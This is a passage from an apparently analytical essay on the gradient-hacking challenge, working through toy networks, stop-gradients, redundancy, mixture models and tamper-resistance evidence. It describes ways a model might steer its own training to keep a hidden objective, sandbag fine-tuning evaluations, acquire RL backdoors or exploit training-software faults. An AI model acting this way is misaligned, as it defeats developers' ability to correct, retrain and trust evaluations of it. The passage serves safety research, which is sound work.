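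Gao also looked for stop-gradients that come with the training process. In reinforcement learning, a language model chooses words or word fragments that become its next inputs, and no gradient passes through that discrete choice. Low-precision arithmetic is another possible source. Training software multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and lowers the factor when a gradient becomes too large to represent. A network with enormous gradients in one part might force the factor down until gradients elsewhere rounded to zero. Ngo listed rounding errors among the possible exploits in *Gradient hacking* (2022), but thought that using them "seems pretty fiddly".

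Third, some other part of the network could depend on the protected part and pull it back after any change. For instance, the honest subnetwork could also use q for its own task. If that subnetwork works best at q = 3, the loss gains a term (q − 3)², and q returns to 3 after a push. If it works best at q = 2.8, q moves to 2.8 and m follows. The honest task then determines the embedded objective, which is why Gao considered this arrangement "pretty unstable". It also seemed unlikely that the rest of the network would use the enforcement mechanism's output, which would leave that mechanism unprotected.

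The last option is to multiply the protected part's output by zero. This stops gradients from reaching the part, but it also stops information from leaving, so the part can't affect the model's output during training. If the zero is a trainable weight, training can raise it, which is the same problem the gradient calculator's wire has.

| Protection | Can the protected part affect the output? | What happens to the protected number after a small push |
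|---|---|---|
| Existing architecture | Yes | There is no trainable number to push |
| Staircase | Yes | It stays where the push left it |
| Another part depends on it | Yes | It returns to the value that the other part needs |
| Multiplication by zero | No | It stays where the push left it |

### What the discussion left open

The discussion produced no proof of impossibility and, like the attempts in Millidge's Conjecture essay, no working example. Gao described the post as brainstorming with many loose threads, and seven weeks later, in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, cited it as an example of a confused way of thinking. The enforcement mechanism was supposed to create an incentive by spoiling the output, but the loss surface is fixed and already includes the spoiled outputs.

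Gao had suggested defining a class of networks that excludes anything as strange as a staircase, then proving that no network in the class can gradient hack. The proposed requirement was that the network be continuous everywhere and differentiable at all but countably many points. Continuity alone is too weak because it allows the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 without a jump although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Requiring differentiability at every point would exclude ReLU. With several parameters, the requirement needs more careful wording, since ReLU(θ₁ + θ₂) has a corner along an entire line, which contains uncountably many points.

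No such proof can cover the challenge's definition, because the one-parameter network that protects θ = 1 with custom activation functions meets all three conditions. That network is continuous and has a slope at all but a few points. A proof might still work for Gao's narrower target, a subnetwork that learns an objective chosen in advance, in an architecture that isn't contrived.

### The EleutherAI design against the conditions

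Hardcoding the objective and the enforcement mechanism makes the four-number network stable. With q = 3 and s = 1 fixed, training brings h to 1 and m to 3 from every starting point, so condition 2a holds. But the loss there is 0, so condition 1 fails. Adding the permanent spoilage raises the loss at m = 3 to 1, but condition 1 still fails because no setting of h and m does better. Only reducing s would lower the loss, and s is no longer a parameter.

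If s is trainable, condition 1 holds because the loss is 0 at s = 0, but condition 2a fails because the slope at s = 1 immediately pushes s down. The design needs an enforcement strength that training could in principle reduce to zero but never does, so the loss must have a hump between s = 1 and s = 0.

The polynomial from the worked example of Wentworth's recipe has such a hump. Suppose the strength is P(θ) = θ³ − 3θ + 3, where θ is trainable, and q = 3 is hardcoded. The loss becomes

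L = (h − 1)² + P(θ)²((m − 3)² + 1)².

Near θ = 1, the lowest value of P is 1, and m = 3 minimises the other factor. The setting h = 1, θ = 1, m = 3 is therefore a strict local minimum with a loss of 1, while θ ≈ −2.10 turns the enforcement off and gives a loss of 0, so conditions 1 and 2a both hold. If m starts at 2 with h = 1 and θ = 1, training moves it to 3 and so gives the malicious part its embedded objective, as intended. The drawback is that the constants −3, 3 and 1 have to be hardcoded, along with q, in an architecture built around them.

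Gao's design still fails condition 2b, because no part of it computes a gradient. One commenter thought this disqualified the project from the start. They argued that only a model that can model its own training can exhibit gradient hacking, and that the EleutherAI group was only demonstrating techniques such a model might use. Gao disagreed. The project aimed to choose weights by hand that, under ordinary training, would lead a subnetwork to learn a completely different objective from the developers' without the whole arrangement breaking down, and Gao counted that as gradient hacking. The challenge's definition is closer to the commenter's view. As before, a separate calculator with fixed weights would supply the missing activations, but the network would not use its results.

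### Two copies of the same logic

The commenter who questioned the project's aim proposed a fifth protection in the same comment. Two separate pieces of logic would each make the network output what the mesa-optimizer's objective calls for. If training changed a weight in one piece, the other would still produce the same output, so the gradient for that weight should be close to zero.

The same idea came up in the comments on Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, where each of the two pieces would make the model fail if some trait changed too much. A critic asked what would ensure that both pieces fired together, and expected training to alter whatever it was. The proposer answered that both could read the same activation, and the critic replied that training would then reduce the weights that produce that activation. Someone else asked how two copies would arise at all, since one of them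 seems useless. That objection doesn't apply when the designer chooses every weight by hand, because it concerns whether training could produce the design.

Redundancy can make gradients vanish. Suppose the two copies output f₁ and f₂, the network uses whichever is smaller of f₁ + f₂ and 1, and both copies output 1. The result is still 1 if f₁ falls to 0.9, or if both fall to 0.8. The gradient is therefore zero for both copies, and both can drift a long way before the result changes.

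One objection to the proposal was that gradient descent does not change one weight at a time, so both copies might change together. The proposer insisted that a weight's gradient is zero if changing that weight alone has no effect. The reply was, "What do you think the gradient of min(x, y) is?" The function has a slope of 1 with respect to the smaller number and 0 with respect to the larger, with a corner where they are equal. Suppose the copies are at 1.00 and 1.01 and training pushes the result up. A step of 0.02 raises the smaller to 1.02, the next step raises the other to 1.03, and the first then goes to 1.04. At each step one copy has a gradient of zero, but both increase over successive steps.

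### Gao's counter-proof and the reply

In the same reply that defended the project's aim, Gao gave a general argument against the scheme. Let C(f₁, f₂) be the function that combines the two outputs, and suppose that it's continuous and has slopes at all but countably many points. (If staircases were allowed, Gao remarked, a designer could use one and skip the second copy.) To protect the copies whenever they agree, C must satisfy

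∂C/∂f₁ = ∂C/∂f₂ = 0 wherever f₁ = f₂.

When both copies output the same number z, the combined output is g(z) = C(z, z). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of C's two partial derivatives, so it is zero for every z and g is constant. The copies therefore can't pass any information to the rest of the network when their outputs match.

| C(f₁, f₂) | Slopes for f₁ and f₂ when both equal z | Value when both equal z |
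|---|---|---|
| (f₁ + f₂)/2 | ½ and ½ | z |
| f₁ × f₂ | z and z | z² |
| 1 − (f₁ − f₂)² | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Only the third function blocks the gradients, and its value doesn't depend on z. The proposer pointed out that such a function can still depend on f₁ and f₂ when they differ, as the third one does. Gao answered that the scheme has a problem if the outputs don't matter when they agree, because it was meant to keep different possible functions stable.

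The proposer also replied that they had not meant a "dedicated" piece of logic, that is, a component that makes the model fail when the two outputs don't satisfy some condition. Such a component would be easy to defeat. Suppose the loss is 10 − (f₁ + f₂) + 100(f₁ − f₂)², where the last term penalizes disagreement. With both copies at 1, raising f₁ alone by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.9, so a method that tried one change at a time would stop there. But gradient flow raises both copies at the same speed, so they never disagree and the penalty stays at zero.

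Dropping the dedicated component doesn't remove the difficulty, because later computation still turns the two outputs into a loss, and C can stand for all of that computation. If the loss has zero slope with respect to each copy at every value on which the copies agree, then the loss is the same for all of those values.

The argument does allow protection at a single value. The loss 1 + (f₁ − 1)² + (f₂ − 1)² has zero slopes at f₁ = f₂ = 1 and varies along the line where the copies agree. But this is an ordinary strict minimum, where changing either copy alone raises the loss, so the copies are no longer redundant. Training restores a weight after a push only if changing that weight alone affects the loss, which contradicts the redundancy the proposal relies on.

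### Why a shield fails condition 2a

The same reasoning applies to any shield, meaning a device that keeps a parameter's gradient at zero at θ_g and at every nearby setting. A small change to that parameter alone doesn't change the loss, so the parameter is a free parameter of the kind abhayesian objected to in Wentworth's proposal, and condition 2a fails.

In the four-number network, we could protect q by rounding it down to a multiple of 0.1 before the rest of the network uses it. If a push moves q from 3.04 to 3.07, the target is still 3.0 and the malicious part behaves exactly as before. But q stays at 3.07. A push to 3.12 changes the target to 3.1, and m moves to match.

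Every gradient hacker needs a zero gradient at θ_g, and a gradient that is zero only there is harmless. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, ojorgensen's 2022 post on the self-check, concludes that a single update leaves a parameter unchanged only if its partial derivative is zero. Lasting protection also requires the derivative to be nonzero on both sides of θ_g, with the sign that pushes the parameter back. Of Gao's four protections, only dependence on another part of the network provides this restoring push. Hardcoding avoids the problem by removing the parameter.

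Software stop-gradients fall outside the challenge for another reason. Larsen and Kwa require the parameters to follow the true gradient of the loss, but a stop-gradient makes training use a false gradient while leaving the loss surface unchanged.

### A mixture of a good model and a bad one

A toy model posted on LessWrong in 2022 tried to influence the gradient without blocking it. A good model and a bad model share control of the output. The good model has a loss of 0. The bad model could achieve a low loss, ε, but it pursues some other goal, and it can see how much weight each model has. Here w is the good model's weight, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is the bad model's weight. If the bad model's loss is f(w), the total is

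w × 0 + (1 − w) × f(w) = (1 − w)f(w).

If f were constant, training would raise w to 1 and the bad model would disappear. The trick is to make the bad model perform worse as the good model gains weight, so quickly that the total loss rises with w. This requires the slope of the total, (1 − w)f′(w) − f(w), to be positive. One solution is

f(w) = (ε + δ)/(1 − w) − δ,

where δ is any positive number. Multiplying by 1 − w gives a total of ε + δw, which has a slope of δ everywhere, so training lowers w until it reaches 0. With ε = δ = 0.1, the bad model's loss is 0.2/(1 − w) − 0.1.

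| w | Bad model's loss | Total loss | Total loss if the bad model's loss stayed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 19.9 | 0.199 | 0.001 |

If w starts at 0.9, it falls by 0.1 per unit of time and reaches 0 after 9 units. Training follows the slope of the loss correctly throughout, yet it replaces a nearly perfect mixture with the bad model.

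A commenter pointed out that any other function f would also work if (1 − w)f(w) increases with w, for example (0.1 + 0.1w²)/(1 − w). But these functions all grow without bound as w approaches 1. For the total to stay at ε or above, f(w) has to be at least ε/(1 − w), which is 100 times ε at w = 0.99.

A model with bounded outputs can't become arbitrarily bad. If the bad model's loss can't exceed 1, its loss reaches that limit at w ≈ 0.82, and above that point the total loss falls as w rises. Training then ends with the good model if w starts above 0.82, and with the bad one if it starts below. Ngo found gradient hacking most plausible in cases like this, where a small difference has a large effect on the rest of training.

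### Why the losses do not simply add

A reader of the 2022 post objected that the loss of a mixture is generally not the weighted sum of the losses. The reader's example used the data points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), which lie on the line Y = X + 1. One model predicts Y = X and the other predicts Y = X + 2. Each is off by 1 on every point, so each has a total squared error of 3, and any weighted average of the losses is also 3. But the average of the two predictions is X + 1, which fits every point, so the mixture has a loss of 0.

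The toy model's author had claimed that under squared error a mixture is never better than either of its components. After seeing the calculation, the author retracted the claim and admitted to struggling to find a task where the losses add up linearly, but still conjectured that they do so approximately in large networks trained on complex tasks.

The reader also argued that if one model is exactly right, giving it more weight always lowers the loss. This holds for the original f. If the target and the good model's output are both 0, the mixture's error is 1 − w times the bad model's error, so its squared error is (1 − w)²f(w). With ε = δ = 0.1, this equals 0.1(1 − w²), which falls from 0.1 at w = 0 to 0.019 at w = 0.9, so training removes the bad model from any starting weight above 0.

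The idea still works if the bad model's performance deteriorates faster as w increases. If its loss is (0.1 + 0.1w)/(1 − w)², the mixture's squared error is 0.1 + 0.1w, the same total as before. The reader's claim holds when the bad model's answers don't depend on w, but the toy model relies on answers that do. The linear formula is also exact if the system picks one model at random for each example, with probabilities w and 1 − w, because its expected loss is then the weighted sum.

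### Training the bad model as well

The toy model trains only the weight w and leaves the bad model's internal parameters alone. The same reader noted that gradient descent would normally optimise those as well. We can see the effect by giving the bad model's reaction to w a trainable strength k between 0 and 1, returning to the linear formula for simplicity:

f(w) = 0.1 + 0.2k·w/(1 − w).

At k = 1 this is the original function, and at k = 0 the bad model doesn't react. The total loss is 0.1 + 0.1w(2k − 1), so its slope is 0.1(2k − 1) with respect to w and 0.2w with respect to k. The slope for k is positive whenever the good model has any weight, so training weakens the reaction from the start. Whether the reaction weakens enough before the good model loses all its weight depends on the starting weight.

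| Starting w | Starting k | What happens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | w falls to 0.75, then k drops below 0.5 and w rises to 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | w reaches 0 while k is still 0.9 | 0.1 |

The outcome depends on whether the starting weight is above or below 0.5. Ngo's argument in *Gradient hacking* allows for both outcomes. Without local optima, he expected training eventually to change the parameters behind a decision to gradient hack, but he thought those parameters might be robust enough for the hack to affect its target much more before then. The toy model's author had a hunch that if the bad model's behaviour were close to the required f, training might push it closer, but when k is the only adjustable part, training pushes in the opposite direction.

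It was also unclear how the bad model would know w. The author didn't expect engineers to feed a model its own weights, but worried that the information might leak into the data in some unexpected way. One commenter thought that a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, could learn to report a combination of its own weights. The same commenter thought that later layers of a feedforward network might estimate the weights of earlier ones, but that nothing would detect changes to the later layers themselves. Another suspected that, without access to the weights, the trick would need reinforcement learning, where the bad model could steer towards situations that make it look better than the good one. The challenge avoids this problem by giving the network all its trainable parameters as inputs.

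### The mixture against the conditions

As posted, the mixture fails conditions 1 and 2a. It fails condition 1 because the total loss is 0.1 + 0.1w for any w from 0 up to just below 1, so the best available setting is the bad model alone, with a loss of 0.1. The only exception would be w = 1, where the formula multiplies zero by infinity. It fails condition 2a because the slope at w = 0 is 0.1 instead of zero. Training stops there only because the toy model forbids negative weights. In the challenge, a parameter can take any value, so w would continue below 0. Condition 2b is easy to meet because the gradient is always 0.1, and any unit that always outputs 0.1 matches it.

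Two changes fix the failures on conditions 1 and 2a. We set w = z² and train z, so that w can't go below 0, and we cap the bad model's error at 1. We also use the squared error of the mixed output, as the challenge requires, again with a target of 0 and a good model that outputs 0. The bad model outputs √(0.1 + 0.1w)/(1 − w) until this reaches 1, at w = 0.6, and outputs 1 for larger w.

| z | w | Bad model's output | Mixture's output | Loss |
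|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.471 | 0.354 | 0.125 |
| 0.775 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Near z = 0 the loss is 0.1 + 0.1z², so training returns z to 0 after any small change, even though the good model would give a loss of 0. The gradient is 0.2z, which a unit can compute from z with a fixed weight of 0.2. All three conditions therefore hold under the original wording if it permits fixed weights. Larsen's amended rule forbids fixed weights. The bad model also doesn't use the gradient, since it responds only to w.

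With these repairs, the mixture's output near z = 0 is √0.1 times √(1 + z²). Apart from the constant factor, this is the output of the all-zero network with custom activation functions. The bad model's reaction to w plays the same role as that network's specially designed units, and the designer must likewise prevent training from changing it. If we let training change only the first 0.1 in the bad model's formula, now called b, the loss near z = 0 becomes b + 0.1z². The slope of the loss with respect to b is 1, so training lowers b to 0, and the bad model learns to give the right answer.

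## Whether the challenge's rules fit the worry behind it

Stephen Fowler, another commenter on the *Challenge*, thought two of its restrictions were too strong. The network has to take its weights as inputs, and training has to return it to the single point θ_g. In a comment he described as off the cuff, he suspected that any solution, whether a construction or a proof of impossibility, would exploit these restrictions and reveal little about real gradient hackers.

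### Clues instead of a full copy

Fowler expected a real model to have clues about its parameters, but not necessarily a full summary of them. The model might work out from its own behaviour how training was changing it, perhaps using a short summary of how it responds to a range of inputs.

He also thought that the weight sharing rule confines θ to a space with only as many dimensions as the network has ordinary inputs. That seems to be a misreading, though he hedged it. The rule restricts the connection weights, but θ can still take any value. For example, in the network a·x + a·a, the two connection weights are always equal, but a can be any number.

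Reading the weights as inputs also matters less than it seems, because an ordinary unit's activation already depends on its weights. If an input always equals 1, a unit that receives it through a weight θ receives θ. We can use this to rebuild the made-to-order one-parameter network. The training example becomes x = 1, the target stays 0, the hidden unit no longer receives θ as an input, and its activation function becomes 2(u − 1). The hidden activation is still 2(θ − 1), so nothing after it changes. This network meets all three conditions without receiving its parameters as inputs, although it still needs a shared weight and a custom output function. Fowler was right that the rule isn't essential, but dropping it doesn't make the example more realistic.

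A summary of its behaviour gives a network less information about itself than that. Suppose a network outputs u·v·x, and all it knows about itself is its output at x = 1. It trains on one example, x = 1 with a target of 5.

| u | v | Output | Loss | Slope for u | Slope for v | Output after one step (learning rate 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5.64 |

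Both settings compute the function 6x, so the clue is 6 in both rows. The gradients differ, so a calculator that uses only the clue cannot produce both of them and cannot meet condition 2b. The last column shows that the two settings no longer compute the same function after a single step. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that two models with identical answers to every query can behave differently after the same update.

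### A function instead of a point

Fowler's second objection was that gradient hacking belongs in "function space" and not in parameter space. A gradient hacker should move toward the set of parameter settings that compute the same function as θ_g, if there is more than one. Condition 2a would then read:

- **2a, for functions:** from every starting point within ε of θ_g, training converges to some setting θ* such that f(x, θ*) = f(x, θ_g) for every input x.

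The words "every input" matter because, if the outputs only had to agree on the training examples, the network could change its behaviour on any other input. Gao's digit classifier, which reacts to the solution to RSA-2048, could lose that reaction and still pass.

The two versions of the condition give different results if we replace θ in the polynomial network with the product uv of two parameters, so the output is (uv)³ − 3uv + 3 and the target is still 0. Every setting with uv = 1 outputs 1 and has a loss of 1. If we push the network from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), training changes u² and v² at the same rate, so their difference stays at 0.21 and the parameters end at about (1.054, 0.949). The output has returned to 1 but the parameters have not returned to (1, 1), so this network fails the original condition and passes the rewritten one.

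The rewritten condition still requires θ_g to be a local minimum. Gradient flow from a nearby setting has to end at a setting that computes the same function as θ_g and therefore has the same loss. Because gradient flow never raises the loss, no nearby setting can have a lower loss than θ_g. The minimum no longer has to be strict, but any nearby setting with an equal loss must already compute the same function, because training could not move away from it without taking the loss below L(θ_g).

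This change would open the problem to ordinary ReLU networks, whose settings lie on curves of equal loss. It would also readmit most shields. For example, rounding q down in the EleutherAI design protects the function from a small push even though q does not return to its earlier value. Free parameters in Wentworth's disconnected calculator would no longer violate condition 2a, but they would still violate condition 2b, because a push to one of the calculator's constants makes its result wrong.

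Condition 2b would therefore need rewriting too. A natural replacement is the slope of each example's squared error with respect to the output, which is 2e, where e is the output minus the target. This slope is the same for any two settings that compute the same function, and it equals 2 in both rows of the table.

But the earlier proof for linear output layers rules this out if a unit in the last hidden layer holds 2e and has its own trainable output weight, which the network does not read. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is four times the loss, so it is zero only if the loss is zero, in which case condition 1 fails. Fowler feared a proof that exploited his two restrictions, but this one uses neither. It covers only calculators in the last hidden layer, because later layers could discard the signal from an earlier one.

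Fowler also doubted that a gradient hacker would preserve even a single function. Training might keep some capabilities, such as the capacity to gradient hack, and lose others. That is closer to Hubinger's scenario, in which a later version of the model keeps the behaviour without the deceptive reasoning. To turn this into a condition, a designer would have to name the surviving property and require training to end at a setting that has it. But that condition would be too easy to meet. A habit that shows only on inputs missing from the training data might survive simply because nothing in the loss pushes against it.

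Fowler wrote "I'll have a crack" but posted no result in the thread. LessWrong's *Gradient hacking* page lists later posts up to March 2026, but none is titled as a solution.

### What exact training on fixed data leaves out

Max H (2023), in *Gradient hacking via actual hacking*, objected that the mathematical setting ignores faults in the training software and hardware that a capable model might exploit. A commenter called this "overkill", since a model that had taken over the computer would have no reason to continue gradient descent. Max H replied that an ordinary software fault might be much easier to find than a solution to the mathematical problem, but might not be enough to take over the machine undetected. The *Challenge* excludes this route by specifying exact gradient flow.

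The challenge also excludes changes to the training data, which are routine in practice. In the polynomial network with a single parameter, θ = 1 is a strict local minimum with a loss of 1 when the target is 0. If developers retrain the same network with a target of 3, the loss is 4 at θ = 1 and 3.88 at both 0.9 and 1.1, so θ = 1 becomes a local maximum. A network that starts at 1.1 now moves to θ ≈ 1.73, where it outputs 3. So even a network that met all the conditions might offer no resistance to training on a new task.

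### Evidence from tamper resistance

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* is about developers who fine-tune a model on new data, made up of questions with known answers, and then test it on fresh questions. They do this in case the model has been sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, so that they will deploy it.

A commenter on the post gave a practical reason to care about gradient hacking. A recent safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) relied on fine-tuning to put an upper limit on how well language models can recognise themselves, but it had a "missing piece" because it had not ruled out gradient hacking.

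Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method the post relies on, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first give a model an ordinary safeguard, such as a trained habit of refusing harmful requests. They then simulate fine-tuning attacks on it, measure how safe the attacked copies are, and adjust the original weights so that such copies come out safer. A second term in the loss preserves the model's general ability.

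Their choice of measure made a large difference. When they trained the model to give the attacker a high loss, the attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps and then quickly came down. When they instead trained the model to keep its probability spread over many possible answers after the attack, it eventually held out for the whole simulated attack. The first result resembles the problem with Hubinger's self-check, where training continued past the barrier.

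The post argues that gradient hacking should be hard too, because TAR fails under several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Either no weights resist fine-tuning, or some do and TAR can't find them. The post calls a proof that no weights do unlikely. The argument therefore depends on gradient hacking being harder than making a model tamper-resistant.

The figure of several hundred steps does not come from the TAR paper, in which Tamirisa and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". They tested up to 26 attacks and gave 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker's computing budget.

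Later work supports the post's view of TAR, though not its number. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its result in the title and includes TAR among the defences tested. Step counts are also hard to compare between papers because, as Hossain, Tseng and colleagues note in *TamperBench* (2026), researchers have no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance and use different datasets, measures and attack settings. Even resisting thousands of steps may not offer much protection, since an attack may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

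The post explicitly assumes a model that is about as capable as a human and not hugely more intelligent than the researchers who work on tamper resistance. Its conclusion covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the many other ways developers train models. The post also concedes that a mesa-optimizer might emerge early in training, whereas developers usually add tamper resistance at the end.

One exception is Deep Ignorance, a project that filtered dangerous material out of the data before the main training run and got much more persistent resistance. The post sets it aside because leaving data out does not seem like a valid way to create a mesa-optimizer. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) weakens the exception further. It reports that a model trained without the filtering can, with few resources, show the same apparent resistance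 after a change in its parameterization (how its parameters encode what it computes).

The network u·v·x shows that the way weights encode a function affects how fast training changes it. Under gradient flow, the output starts to fall from 6 toward the target of 5 at a speed of 26 if the weights are (2, 3), and 36.5 if they are (4, 1.5). Both networks end at 5, but an evaluator who stops after a fixed number of steps could mistake the slower one for a resistant one.

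That is also the weak point in the argument from TAR. A tamper-resistant model has to withstand any attack an opponent chooses, for as long as the opponent likes, while a sandbagging model would only have to survive one evaluation, perhaps a predictable one with a limited number of steps. Changing slowly might be enough for that, so TAR's failures against determined attackers may overstate the difficulty. But TAR has training tools that no model is known to have, and it would be surprising if a model could do better through its outputs alone. The claim that this would be hard for current models seems reasonable.

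Commenters were more worried about reinforcement learning. One suggested that a model could use that stage to acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Developers who didn't know the trigger might then find it impractical to remove the behaviour by later fine-tuning.

### How later writers describe the challenge

People who have mentioned the problem since 2023 generally treat it as open. A June 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which links to the *Challenge*, argued for research into how hard alignment is. It listed attempts to construct gradient hackers as one way to demonstrate specific failures, but reported no attempt. In the comments on Kwa's dialogue with Bird Concept and Raemon, a member of the MIRI team mentioned "writing an Alignment Forum post for less dangerous ideas like we did once" as a way to get feedback without publishing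 impressive results. This probably refers to the *Challenge*, but the comment doesn't discuss what came of it.

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one participant said that gradient hacking is uncontroversially possible in reinforcement learning, but that whether it is possible in ordinary training on fixed data is still disputed. They added that, as far as they knew, nobody had in three years answered an open invitation to provide even a toy example. A later comment traces the invitation to Millidge's essay and doesn't mention Larsen and Kwa.

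Another participant thought gradient hacking was obviously possible but doubted that anyone would find toy examples, because it requires "a pretty high degree of situational awareness", meaning roughly that the model understands that it is in training and how training works. They defined gradient hacking as a model making gradients do something the experimenters would not approve of, despite the model giving good outputs.

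That is a different phenomenon from the one in the *Challenge*. Condition 1 requires the network to perform worse than it could, and none of the conditions requires awareness. The made-to-order network meets them with one parameter. If the commenter is right, neither these examples nor any other small network could be evidence for or against the dangerous kind of gradient hacking.

Like Gao, the first participant replied that the loss surface is fixed once the developers have chosen the data. They said training might well settle in a valley that suits an agent inside the model, and that the agent's goals might be part of the reason the valley exists. They were unsure whether an agent could deliberately make that outcome more likely, and thought the practical question was how far developers could prevent it by selecting, filtering or supplementing the training data.

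The claim that nobody has answered the invitation depends on what counts as an answer. Wentworth's hardcoded calculator, which he proposed in the comments on the *Challenge*, arguably satisfied Larsen and Kwa's original wording. The same participant later made the narrower claim that, as far as they knew, nobody had produced an example of practical gradient hacking in ordinary training, flaws in the optimizer aside.
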